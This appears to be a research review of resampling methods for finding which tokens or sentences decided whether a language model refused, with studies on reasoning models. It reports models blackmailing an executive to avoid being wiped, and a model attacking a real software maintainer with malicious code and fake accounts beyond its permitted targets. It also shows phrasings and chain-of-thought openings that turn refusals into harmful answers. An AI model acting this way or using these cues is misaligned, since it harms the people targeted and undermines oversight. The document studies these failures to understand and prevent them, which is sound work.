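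Northcott suggests that an event can count as a cause because it raises the probability of its effect later, even if not at once. He thinks this reflects a human habit of judging causes as if the world were deterministic. The philosopher Igal Kvart also considers later events. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too, so they may make thrombosis less likely overall. Among women who do not become pregnant, the pills make it more likely. Kvart therefore counts them as a cause, unless some further event that they did not bring about cancels the increase. Similarly, asking a model for every step might make it refuse more often, but make a full answer more likely among responses that open with "Here".

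Hitchcock, in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, prefers to ask what the event is compared with. The slice caused the hole-in-one compared with not swinging at all, but compared with a clean hit, the ball went in despite the slice. This approach works well for tokens because the model assigns a probability to every alternative. The opening "This" left a 12% chance of an answer. Suppose "I'm" would have left a 1% chance and "Here" a 76% chance. Then "This" raised the chance of an answer compared with "I'm" and lowered it compared with "Here". Eells compares the chance after a token with the chance just before it, which is the average over everything the model might have written there.

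### When two phrases both favour an answer

Some events raise the probability of an outcome without causing it. In one of Hitchcock's examples, two gunmen fire at a vase, each with a 50% chance of hitting it. The first hits and the second misses. The second shot raised the vase's chance of shattering from 50% to 75%, but it didn't break the vase. The probability's trajectory can show this, because once the second bullet has veered off course, the vase is exactly as likely to shatter as if the second gunman had never fired.

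Hitchcock contrasts this with a case in which two people each turn a light source by 30 degrees, and the two turns together give a photon a 75% chance of passing through a filter. The photon passes, and nothing happens after the turns that would justify crediting one rather than the other.

Suppose a prompt contains both "I am a doctor" and "this is for a novel", and each phrase makes an answer more likely. At any single token, both phrases affect the same logits, and one random draw then selects the token. Over several tokens, one phrase may stop having an effect while the other still has one. If the response begins "In your story, the character could", an investigator can keep that opening, delete the doctor phrase from the prompt and resample. If the refusal probability stays the same, the doctor phrase no longer affects whether the model refuses, though it might have helped to produce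 the opening. The test has to be done early in the response, because deleting either phrase will probably change little once most of the answer is written.

Hitchcock doubts that this approach solves the problem in general. It works best if the second bullet's chance of hitting drops to exactly zero, but people know which shot broke the vase without checking whether that chance dropped to zero.

### What replays show about the original run

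A trajectory describes what would happen if someone returned to a certain point in the text and let the model continue from there. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen used a similar idea to argue that undetermined choices are matters of chance. In his example, quoted in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument* (Bernáth and Tőzsér, 2020), Alice tells the truth when she could have lied. God then returns the universe a thousand times to its state a minute before she spoke and lets events run again. The proportion of replays in which she tells the truth settles down, perhaps to about half. Someone who has watched 726 replays will find it hard to believe that anything but chance will decide the 727th. The 727th replay starts from the same state as the original, so chance decided the original too, and would have done so even if God had never replayed anything.

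Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, objects that the proportion of replays in which Alice lies need not settle. It must settle only if every replay has the same definite probability of a lie, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. Alice might lie once, tell the truth nine times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times and so on, and the proportion would swing back and forth forever. Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, defends the thought experiment against Buchak. Even if Buchak is right about Alice, the objection doesn't apply to a language model, because its sampler is designed to give every run of the same prompt the same probability of a refusal.

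In another reply, Timothy O'Connor argues that a person with a 0.8 probability of going to the pub still decides each time whether to go, and the probability only predicts how often they will. Bernáth and Tőzsér answer that someone who decides every case also decides the overall proportion, which leaves nothing for the probability to explain. This answer is less convincing when applied to random seeds. The 100 seeds together determined that there would be 90 refusals, but almost any other 100 seeds would also have given roughly 90, which the refusal rate can explain and the particular seeds used can't.

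The result of a replay also depends on what the investigator restores. In van Inwagen's thought experiment, God restores everything. An investigator who does the same, including the state of the random number generator, will get sample 37 again every time, apart from rounding differences. *The replay argument against agential control* (Pruss, 2022) likewise includes the same outcome on every replay among the possible results of van Inwagen's experiment. Replays otherwise vary only when they use new random numbers, so their variation doesn't show that the original output was undetermined.

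Where the replay starts matters just as much. Of the replays that start from the prompt, 90% end in a refusal, compared with 35% from "This can" and 2% from "This can be done". All three figures apply to sample 37, but the first would be the same for any sample from this prompt. To measure the effect of the word "can" in sample 37, an investigator has to compare replays that start just before it with replays that start just after it.

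## Resampling methods that locate where an output diverged

Resampling methods compare replays from just before and just after a word, and repeat the comparison along the whole response, so the investigator doesn't need to suspect a particular word in advance. Each continuation uses fresh random numbers, so these methods measure how often a behaviour follows a given prefix. Unlike Gumbel-max counterfactuals, they aren't meant to establish what one particular output would have been.

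Researchers developed most of these methods on questions with a correct answer, where an answer key replaces the judge. The methods need little change to work on refusals. For example, Ri and colleagues sampled eight final responses from each partly written chain of thought and used classifiers to label them as refusals or compliance.

### Forking Paths Analysis

Much of the later work builds on the method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, which Eric Bigelow and three colleagues posted in December 2024. The method is meant to find forking tokens, where a likely alternative token would have led to very different outcomes. It has four steps.

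1. Have the model write one response, the base path, and record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at every position.
2. At each position, take up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. Add each of them in turn to the text so far, and let the model write 30 continuations.
3. Have a second model read off the final answer of each continuation.
4. For each candidate token w at position t, work out the outcome distribution o(t, w), which is the share of each answer among its continuations. Then average over the candidates, weighting each by its probability:

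o(t) = Σ p(w) × o(t, w)

When the outcomes are refusing and not refusing, o(t) is the probability of refusal just before the token, and o(t, w) is the probability of refusal if the model writes w. In sample 37, the refusal probability is 0.88 after "This" and 0.35 after "This can".

Bigelow's group then applied two tests. The change-point test checks for lasting shifts along the base path. It measures how far each outcome distribution is from the one at the start and fits straight lines to these distances. The group counted a path as containing a break if the data favoured at least one break over none by a factor of more than 9.

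At each position, the survival test considers the tokens that the model could have written but didn't, and adds up the probabilities of those whose outcome distributions are far from that of the base path's own token. The sum is the chance of leaving the path at that position, and the survival rate is the chance of reaching the end without leaving it. Twenty positions with a 5% chance of leaving at each would give a survival rate of 36%. The group's main threshold for "far" was a distance of 0.6, which is a difference of 42 percentage points when there are only two outcomes, such as refusing and not refusing.

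The table gives the results for GPT-3.5, now an old model, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | Base paths with a change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Ending a short story | 7% | 0.27 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Linked factual questions (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
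| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |

The coin-flip task shows how different the two tests are. No base path had a sudden break, but on average there was an 80% chance of drawing some token that would have sharply changed the likely outcome. The change-point test is more useful for a non-refusal such as sample 37, because it examines the path the model took. The survival test suits the 90 refusals, because it can show how close each came to a different outcome.

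Some forks came at obviously important words. One question depended on which American actress was born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the base path continued with "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Other forks came at punctuation. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by". The parenthesis only introduced a unit that the calculation didn't need.

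In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drew 128 continuations from points along mathematical solutions and found that the chance of a correct answer sometimes jumped at steps that looked trivial. Resampling can therefore locate turning points that reading the text does not explain.

Two of the method's settings need to change for a case like sample 37. The method used the greedy response as its base path, which in the running example would probably be a refusal, so an investigator has to use the text of sample 37 instead. The 5% cut-off is also too high, because while a refusal is still likely, only an improbable token can make it much less likely. The investigator should include the token the model wrote, however improbable it was.

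### Telling a fork from sampling error

Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true refusal rate after some prefix is 50%, the estimate can easily fall anywhere from 32% to 68%, so two neighbouring positions may look very different even when their true rates are the same. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the unevenness in such curves is sampling error. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions to two models with 8 billion parameters. They sampled at every token for one model and at every sentence for the other, drawing 200 continuations for each likely token at that position, or 1,000 for two of the questions.

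With that many continuations, the curves became smooth almost everywhere and changed abruptly only at a few forking points. The error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of continuations, as it must be for independent draws, so halving it takes four times as many. The smoothness is more informative because it implies that most tokens in a response barely affect its outcome.

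One can also build the sampling error into the definition of a turning point. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, had seven small models solve 230 mathematics problems each, and drew 64 continuations after every token. They call a token a cliff if the estimated chance of a correct answer falls by more than

0.1 + 1.645 × √(a(1 − a)/64 + b(1 − b)/64)

where a is the estimate before the token and b the estimate after it. In practice, this requires a fall of at least 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the two estimates. There were 709 cliffs in 358 of the 1,610 responses. About a third of those 358 responses still reached the correct answer, often because the model noticed a mistake and corrected it.

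Ko and colleagues then resampled the failed responses from just before and just after the first cliff, because a search through hundreds of noisy estimates tends to pick out drops exaggerated by chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, the success rate was 60% from before the cliff and 23% from after it, so most of the drop was real. For Qwen3-4B on the same problems, the rates were 38% and 36%, though only four responses qualified.

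The martingale property provides another check that needs no sampling. If a token had probability q, it lowers the chance of success by (1 − q) × (r − b), where b is the chance of success after that token and r is the average chance after the other tokens. A token with a probability of 99% can therefore lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point. Yet Ko and colleagues class about 200 of the 709 cliffs as deterministic, meaning that the model gave the token a probability above 99%, so a fall of 18 points at one of these tokens can't be real.

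Most of these cliffs are probably sampling errors. When the success rate is near 50%, about one token in 300 would meet the definition by chance, and a long solution contains many hundreds of tokens. Other cliffs may be side effects of restarting the model partway through a text. Ko and colleagues treat deterministic cliffs as a real kind of failure that makes up a larger share of the cliffs in larger models. If the cliffs are not real, that larger share needs another explanation.

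### Finding forks with fewer continuations

Drawing continuations after every token takes a lot of computation, because the number of tokens to generate grows with the square of the response's length. Forking Paths Analysis used about a million tokens for each base path, and Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 hours of processor time.

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a faster search, which its developers used to create training data.

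1. Estimate the success rate at the beginning and at the end of a response.
2. If the two rates differ by more than a chosen gap, split the text in half and estimate the rate at the midpoint.
3. Do the same with each half, and stop when the difference across a piece is below the gap or the piece is a single token.

A binary search can locate the token where the refusal probability changed, by resampling continuations from different points in the response to estimate that probability. If a response of 1,000 tokens has one turning point, the search takes about 12 estimates instead of 1,000. It suits non-refusals well because the refusal probability must fall to 0 by the end of the response, even if it was 0.90 at the start. If the fall consists of many small steps, the search finds no single responsible token, which indicates that the change was gradual. The search can also miss a token whose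 effect later tokens cancel, so it is sure to find every large change only if the probability moves mostly in one direction.

Checking at regular intervals has the same weakness. Ko and colleagues compared rates every four tokens and caught only 41% of their cliffs. Some of the missed cliffs were presumably false alarms, but the results of Bigelow and colleagues also suggest that regular checks miss changes. Near forking points, with 30 continuations, the average error in their estimates was 0.07 when they sampled at every fourth token and 0.16 at every sixteenth. Spacing the samples further apart did not increase the error, because they were already missing the fork altogether.

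Bigelow and colleagues instead reduce the number of samples needed by smoothing. Their program first divides the response wherever it detects an abrupt change. Within each segment, it combines counts from neighbouring positions, giving the nearest the most weight. When they sampled at every fourth token, smoothing five continuations per candidate token was as accurate as using 25 without smoothing. This fivefold advantage shrank to a factor of 3.3 at 30 continuations and disappeared at 100.

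Smoothing helps least at the largest forks, where the outcome distribution changed by 20 percentage points or more. The smoothed estimates there were slightly worse than the raw ones. The program's 90% intervals were much too narrow, containing the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time, and Bigelow and colleagues advise against using them. They tested only multiple-choice questions and fairly short responses, so it is unclear how well the method would work on long free-form answers.

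*Entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, can suggest where to resample. It takes little compute, since one forward pass over a finished text gives its value at every position. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), resampling where entropy had jumped led to more varied continuations and final answers than resampling elsewhere. But entropy can also be high when the likely next words lead to the same outcome, so high-entropy positions are only candidates for where the output diverged.

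A chosen token's low probability is no better a guide. In an example from the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, many tokens in a solution by GPT-4o were less likely than the word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31. Most of those tokens had little effect on the chance of a correct answer, while "negative" raised it greatly.

### Comparing sentences instead of tokens

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and few readers could make sense of a result for each token. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore resample at the start of each sentence. They studied a 14-billion-parameter model on ten mathematics questions that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence S, the method works as follows.

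1. Cut the response just before S and draw 100 continuations, each of which begins with some new sentence T.
2. Discard the continuations in which T means much the same as S. A separate model scores the similarity of the two sentences, and T counts as different if the score is below the median for all pairs of sentences in the data.
3. Cut the response just after S and draw 100 continuations that keep it.
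4. Compare the final answers in the two groups:

importance(S) = D[p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. Bogdan and colleagues call the result the *counterfactual importance* of the sentence.

The second step can make a large difference. Suppose the model expresses a certain idea, in one wording or another, in 80% of its continuations. It refuses 35% of the time with the idea and 95% of the time without it. The refusal rate just before the sentence is then 47%, so a plain before-and-after comparison gives a fall of 12 percentage points. Comparing continuations with and without the idea gives a fall of 60 points. Eells makes the plain comparison, and the filtered one is closer to Hitchcock's proposal to compare an event with a specified alternative. Filtering shrinks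 the sample, since only about 20 of the 100 continuations would remain in the first group.

The divergence would be high whether a sentence made a refusal much more likely or much less likely, so anyone who uses the method to study a missing refusal should also report the two refusal rates.

Sentences in which the model made a plan, or expressed doubt and went back over its work, had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts had less. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, ranks calculations highest. The rankings differ because a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already certain to happen once the model has chosen a plan.

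One question asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning first led toward 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer immediately doesn't detect this rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

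Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle outcomes with several sufficient causes. If two sentences in a chain of thought are each enough to make the model answer a request, replacing either one will leave the refusal rate unchanged, so both will seem unimportant.

### Ideas that come back

A similar problem arises when a model repeats itself. Suppose sample 37 had included the sentence "The user is a doctor, so this is safe to explain". If the investigator replaces it, the model may make the same point two sentences later, and the original sentence will seem to have had no effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by measuring a sentence's *resilience*, the number of times one has to remove an idea before the model stops restating it.

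1. Cut the response just before the sentence and draw a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is most similar to the original.
3. If it is similar enough to express the same idea, cut the text there and draw again.
4. Count the rounds until the idea no longer appears.

They then calculate importance again, using only the continuations in which the idea never returns.

Macar and colleagues' main case is a test in which a model acts as an email assistant at a company. The emails show that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair, and their chains of thought often include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which makes self-preservation an obvious explanation. Macar and colleagues took 20 blackmail responses from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations for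 every sentence.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance was also negligible, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. For a binary outcome with a probability near 50%, a divergence of 0.003 is a change of about four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

The high score for planning sentences is partly a product of the method. If the sentence is a plan to threaten Johnson, the model mostly does something else in the continuations where this idea never returns, so blackmail will be rare among them whether or not the original sentence had any influence. The result for self-preservation doesn't have this weakness, because completely removing self-preservation sentences still made almost no difference.

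That result concerns what the models wrote. A model's internal workings may differ from its text, so Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and don't claim that self-preservation plays no part in the models' behaviour. A model could also be responding to the threat in the emails without stating a goal. Likewise, if removing "The user is a doctor" from a chain of thought changes nothing, the doctor phrase in the prompt may still have lowered the refusal rate.

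### Why handwritten edits can mislead

Writing a replacement sentence by hand would take less computation than drawing many continuations to find a suitable one. Macar and colleagues tested whether this works, using the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a wish to pause into the models' reasoning. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. They compared them with *on-policy* sentences, which the model itself had produced at that point in the text.

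The on-policy sentences had much larger effects than the handwritten ones, and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. The handwritten sentences mostly left its rate almost unchanged. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the on-policy ones. It changed its immediate plan about equally often after both, in 65% and 67% of cases. The difference in outcomes must therefore depend largely on whether the change lasted.

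A weak effect from a handwritten sentence is thus poor evidence that the idea in it doesn't matter. On-policy text also fits the question better, whatever the size of the effect. Someone who asks why sample 37 was not a refusal wants to know about the texts the model was likely to write, whereas inserting a sentence the model would never produce shows how to steer the model.

### When there is no turning point

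All of these methods can be applied to a response with no decisive token or sentence. Macar and colleagues studied such responses by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which a misleading hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each, they chose a response in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint.

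They then cut the chain of thought after each sentence, placed the first part under the same question without the hint, and drew 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the included part got longer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no large jump at any one sentence, possibly because the hint affected many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

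Some rise was inevitable, because every chosen response ended with the hinted answer. The informative results are the shape of the rise and the finding that a model without the hint usually accepted the biased reasoning and continued it. If "I am a doctor" works in the same way, the refusal probability will decline a little with each sentence. An investigator who identified the sentence with the largest fall as the turning point would then mostly be reporting sampling error.

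When each sentence has a small effect, it can help to resample a little from many responses instead of heavily from one. Macar and colleagues did this with a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings to estimate how much each kind of statement changed the interview rate on average. Remarks that the candidate had held more senior jobs, for instance, made an interview less likely. These averages help explain how often a model makes a decision, but a remark's effect in a particular response can differ from the average.

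### Attribution without resampling

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) argues that resampling is not local enough, because it concerns the many texts a model might have written rather than the one the user has. The paper adds that resampling requires far more computation than its own method, AttriCoT, which works on the finished text.

1. Divide the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences.
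2. Delete one unit and run the model over the remaining text, without generating anything new.
3. Record how much the deletion changes the log probability of each later unit.
4. Repeat for every unit, and fit a linear model that gives each unit a score for its influence on each later one.

A response with 100 units takes about 100 forward passes, plus a few for the prompt. Resampling the same response at every sentence would take 10,000 continuations.

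Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT by deleting the units it scored highest and measuring how much less likely the later text became. AttriCoT did better than the closest existing method for almost every combination of four models and five sets of questions. But this test favours AttriCoT, because it measures almost the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates. The closest existing method also came from *Thought Anchors*, but it hides one sentence at a time from the rest of the text instead of resampling.

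The method is useful for finding which earlier sentences made the words of a response likely. But the probability of particular words can change a great deal while the refusal rate stays the same. For example, deleting "I am a doctor" would make the sentence "As a doctor, you will know the risks" much less likely, even if the model would still answer the request.

A more basic difficulty is that AttriCoT explains units that are in the text, and sample 37 contains no refusal. The investigator could measure the probability of one standard refusal at each point, but a model can refuse in many ways. Resampling covers all of them, because the judge only has to recognise a refusal when one appears. Resampling is also more local than the objection suggests, since every continuation starts from the exact words the model had written up to that point.

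### Claims about a missing refusal

The table gives an example, with invented numbers, of what each method could establish about sample 37.

| Method | A claim it could support |
|---|---|
| Forking Paths Analysis | The model refuses 35% of the time after "This can", and 94% of the time after the other tokens it was likely to write |
| Counterfactual importance | It refuses 20% of the time if it keeps the third sentence, and 60% if it writes a sentence with a different meaning |
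| Importance with resilience | It refuses 85% of the time if the idea in the third sentence never appears |
| Moving text to another prompt | After the first five sentences, it refuses 15% of the time even without "I am a doctor" in the prompt |
| AttriCoT | Deleting "I am a doctor" makes the wording of the answer less likely |

Each of the first four claims gives a refusal rate for continuations from a certain prefix, and the first two also give the rate for the alternatives. The size of the difference depends on the alternatives. Suppose that after "This" the model writes "is" 80% of the time, "might" 10% and "can" 10%, and that it refuses in 97% of cases after "is", 70% after "might" and 35% after "can". Then "can" lowers the refusal rate by 62 percentage points compared with "is", but by only 35 compared with "might". A claim that "can" made a refusal less likely should therefore name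 the alternative, which should be one that the model had a fair chance of writing.

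## Where refusals are decided in reasoning models

In most of the examples so far, the model produced sample 37 without reasoning first. A model that answers this way usually refuses in its first few words or not at all. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* cites 2024 work that found safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. That fits the earlier example of a small model that began 87 of its 91 refusals with the same words.

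Many newer models write a chain of thought before answering. The prompt might settle whether the model refuses, the outcome might develop during the reasoning, or it might still be open when the final answer begins. The study used resampling to find out which, and it is probably the closest experiment to the question about sample 37.

### How much of the outcome the reasoning settles

The researchers collected 1,946 prompts from five public test sets, including both borderline and plainly harmful requests so that the models would refuse some and answer others. Three of the four models they tested had learned to reason through distillation, which means imitating texts from a larger "teacher" model. These were Qwen3-8B and two models taught by DeepSeek-R1, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned by reinforcement learning, which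 included training to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought.

Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five separate final answers per chain, for up to 25 answers per prompt. The StrongREJECT judge, which was given the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning, scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer). The researchers then calculated the standard deviation of all the scores for each prompt, and the standard deviation of the scores within each chain of thought, averaged over the chains.

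The study illustrates the comparison with a prompt that has two chains. Every answer scores 0 after the first chain and 1 after the second. The spread is 0 within each chain but 0.5 across the whole prompt, so the choice of chain accounts for all the variation. If both chains had led to refusals half of the time, the spread would have been 0.5 both within each chain and across the prompt, and the choice of chain would not have mattered.

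In all four models, fixing the reasoning chain reduced the spread in scores for a substantial share of the prompts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average spread within a chain was only 0.003. If a chain's five scores include both a refusal and a full answer, their spread is at least 0.4, so fewer than about one chain in 100 can have led to both. The average is this low partly because of how often the model refuses, since on a prompt it always refuses, the outcome is the same whatever the reasoning.

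Some reduction would have appeared even if the chains had no effect, because the measured spread of five scores tends to be smaller than that of 25. For a prompt with a refusal rate of 0.90 after every chain, the average spread would be about 0.28 over 25 responses and less than 0.20 over five. But sample size can't explain the clearest cases, in which some chains led only to refusals and others only to answers. If the refusal rate were 50% after every chain, the responses would be unanimous within each of the five chains for only about one prompt in a million.

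The comparison also supports a causal conclusion. Two chains for the same prompt differ only because of sampling noise, and the final answers are sampled with fresh noise, so only the text of the chain could produce a correlation between chains and answers.

For the running example, it is easier to work with variances (squared standard deviations), because they add up. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), and it divides into two parts:

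p(1 − p) = average variance within a chain + variance of the refusal rates between chains

Suppose the model always refuses after 80% of its chains and refuses half of the time after the other 20%. The refusal rate is then 0.90 and the total variance is 0.09. The final answers contribute 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, and the chains contribute the remaining 0.04. The total variance also equals the expected sum of the squared changes in a sample's refusal probability, so on average changes during the reasoning contribute 0.04 to that sum and changes after it contribute 0.05. Sample 37 answered, so its chain must have been among the 20%, and it still had a 50% chance of refusing when its reasoning ended. If the model instead always answered after 10% of its chains and always refused after the others, the chains would contribute the whole 0.09, and sample 37 would have been certain to answer by the time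 its reasoning ended.

A prompt with no spread is harder to interpret. The prompt may determine the outcome by itself, or, as the study points out, the model may decide during the reasoning and happen to reach the same decision every time.

### Early in one model, gradual in another

To find where in the reasoning the outcome was decided, the researchers sampled ten continuations from the prompt and ten more after each sentence of the reasoning. They did this for the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B, using 32 prompts per model.

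In the distilled Llama model, the spread fell sharply near the start of the chain and stayed low, and in many cases it was close to zero after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole chain.

Scores in individual GPT-OSS-20B chains tended to shift gradually, which suggests that the gradual decline in the average doesn't come only from combining chains that each turn at a single sentence in a different place. This evidence is weak because, with ten continuations, a true rate of 50% can easily look like 20% or 80%, so one large step is hard to tell from several smaller ones. Ten refusals in a row are also compatible with a true answer rate of up to 26%, so a refusal that looks settled after the first sentence may only be likely.

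The results also depend on which prompts the researchers chose. They required the scores to have a spread of at least 0.43 across the whole prompt and at most 0.03 within a chain. If all five chains finished and the scores were close to 0 or 1, a prompt passed only if two or three of its chains led to answers and no chain gave mixed results. The prompt in the running example would usually fail this test. A prompt with a refusal rate of 0.90 would pass only about 8% of the time, even if its outcome were always settled by the end of the reasoning. Choosing prompts on which the reasoning makes a difference was sensible, since resampling can't find a turning point where the outcome never varies. But the results describe evenly balanced prompts, and rare non-refusals may arise differently.

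StrongREJECT scores are also hard to interpret because they measure how useful an answer is as well as whether the model refused. An average of 0.5 might mean that half of the continuations were refusals and half were full answers, or that all of them were half-useful. In the second case, the spread would be zero and the outcome would look settled. A vague reply that never refuses can also score near 0, as a refusal does.

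### Nearly the same opening, opposite outcomes

To look more closely at the first sentence, the researchers then took opening sentences written by the distilled Llama model, put each one back at the start of a chain and drew 15 continuations. The table gives the average scores for five openings that all restate the same harmful request. The last column shows the results of giving the same openings to the distilled Qwen model.

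| How the chain of thought opens | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is asking me how to do this | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Someone is asking a really concerning question | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| I'm trying to figure out how someone might do this | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| I'm trying to figure out how someone could do this | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone about this | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The first and third openings mean nearly the same thing, but the Llama model refused in all 15 continuations of one and answered in almost all continuations of the other. The opening that led to refusals notes that somebody is asking, while the other treats the question as the model's own puzzle. That difference doesn't reliably predict refusal, because the opening in the last row also treats the question as the model's own puzzle, and the Llama model mostly refused after it. For the Qwen model, the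 scores in that row had a spread of 0.50, about the largest possible, so the continuations must have been a mixture of refusals and full answers.

Counterfactual importance leaves out replacement sentences of similar meaning. Because the first and third openings are similar, this method could exclude the comparison that reveals the difference here.

The pattern largely carried over from Llama to Qwen, which was also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suggest that both models learned to link certain openings with refusals from the roughly 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 texts they were trained on. If so, whether an opening leads to an answer or a refusal depends partly on what DeepSeek-R1 tended to write. But the researchers tested the transfer in only one direction and didn't try the openings on DeepSeek-R1 itself. It is also unclear whether distillation explains why Llama's outcomes settle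 earlier than GPT-OSS-20B's, because the two models differ in size as well as training.

On the dependency account, the opening sentence is a good explanation of why the model answered in one of these samples instead of refusing. If the Llama model had begun with "someone is asking me", it would almost certainly have refused. The opening doesn't explain why the model drew that opening in the first place, just as the effect of "can" didn't explain why sample 37 contained the word. But a developer who knows which openings are dangerous can try to make them rarer.

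The researchers also looked for refusals inside the models. Earlier work had found a single direction in the hidden states that controls refusal in older models without a chain of thought. Removing it reliably stopped those models from refusing and did little other damage. In the four reasoning models, removing such a direction made harmful answers more common, but less reliably, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30%. This would be expected if refusals in reasoning models depend on more of the text, but the method may also have found a poor direction.

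### Replaying a real failure

Investigators have also used replays to study a failure that affected people outside a laboratory. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models cybersecurity exercises with internet access. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. The missing behaviour was stopping when the only way forward required going beyond the permitted targets, rather than refusing the whole exercise.

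Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The rate also combines runs that were not all on the same task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that mistakes in some tasks put the intended solution off limits.

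In the transcript of the worst run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so perhaps it attacked them because it thought they were part of a simulation. But one transcript can't show whether the attack depended on that idea. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

1. They took the transcript at one point, just before the model submitted the malicious code, and condensed it into a summary, as software commonly does when a long task outgrows the text a model can take in.
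2. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.
3. They made up to 16 further edits, which indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the responses of the outside world.

The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no further edits to all 16. The edits did not make Mythos 5 attack less often. With all 16, it continued in 25 runs out of 25, so the true chance that it would stop is probably below 11%. When the researchers added a section that told it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25. An explicit prohibition therefore affected its behaviour far more than did the facts that made the attack wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a similar result for a different incident. Mythos 5 still took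 offensive actions after investigators edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation.

The researchers also asked the model direct questions, starting from the same summaries. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Given the same starting text, it would usually carry on with the attack if nobody asked about it, even though it would usually describe the attack as harmful when asked. Six of the seven models compared showed this gap to some degree. The result depends on the wording of the question, though. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap.

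These rates weaken the explanation that the transcript suggests, but they don't rule it out. Mythos 5 sometimes wrote that the maintainer was simulated even after the summary had stated the opposite, so the idea could return after being edited out. In the runs with all 16 edits, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, and the model claimed more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the increase, since a second model judged that Mythos 5's observations pointed against the claim in 18 of the 25 runs and supported it in only one. The attack seems to have led to the claim at least as much as the reverse, which Järviniemi and colleagues call a form of "motivated reasoning".

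All of these replays begin at the same late point, after the model had set up an account and approached the project. They show that it would rarely stop from there, but they don't show why it started. To find the turning point, the researchers would also have had to resample from several earlier points. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less common and that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun, which suggests that the turning point came earlier.

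The replays also did not reproduce the original run exactly. Even the version without further edits replaced the full text with a summary and changed some of the wording. For the other models, the summary described work by Mythos 5 that they might never have done themselves. Their rates show how often they would continue such an attack, which may differ from how often they would begin one.

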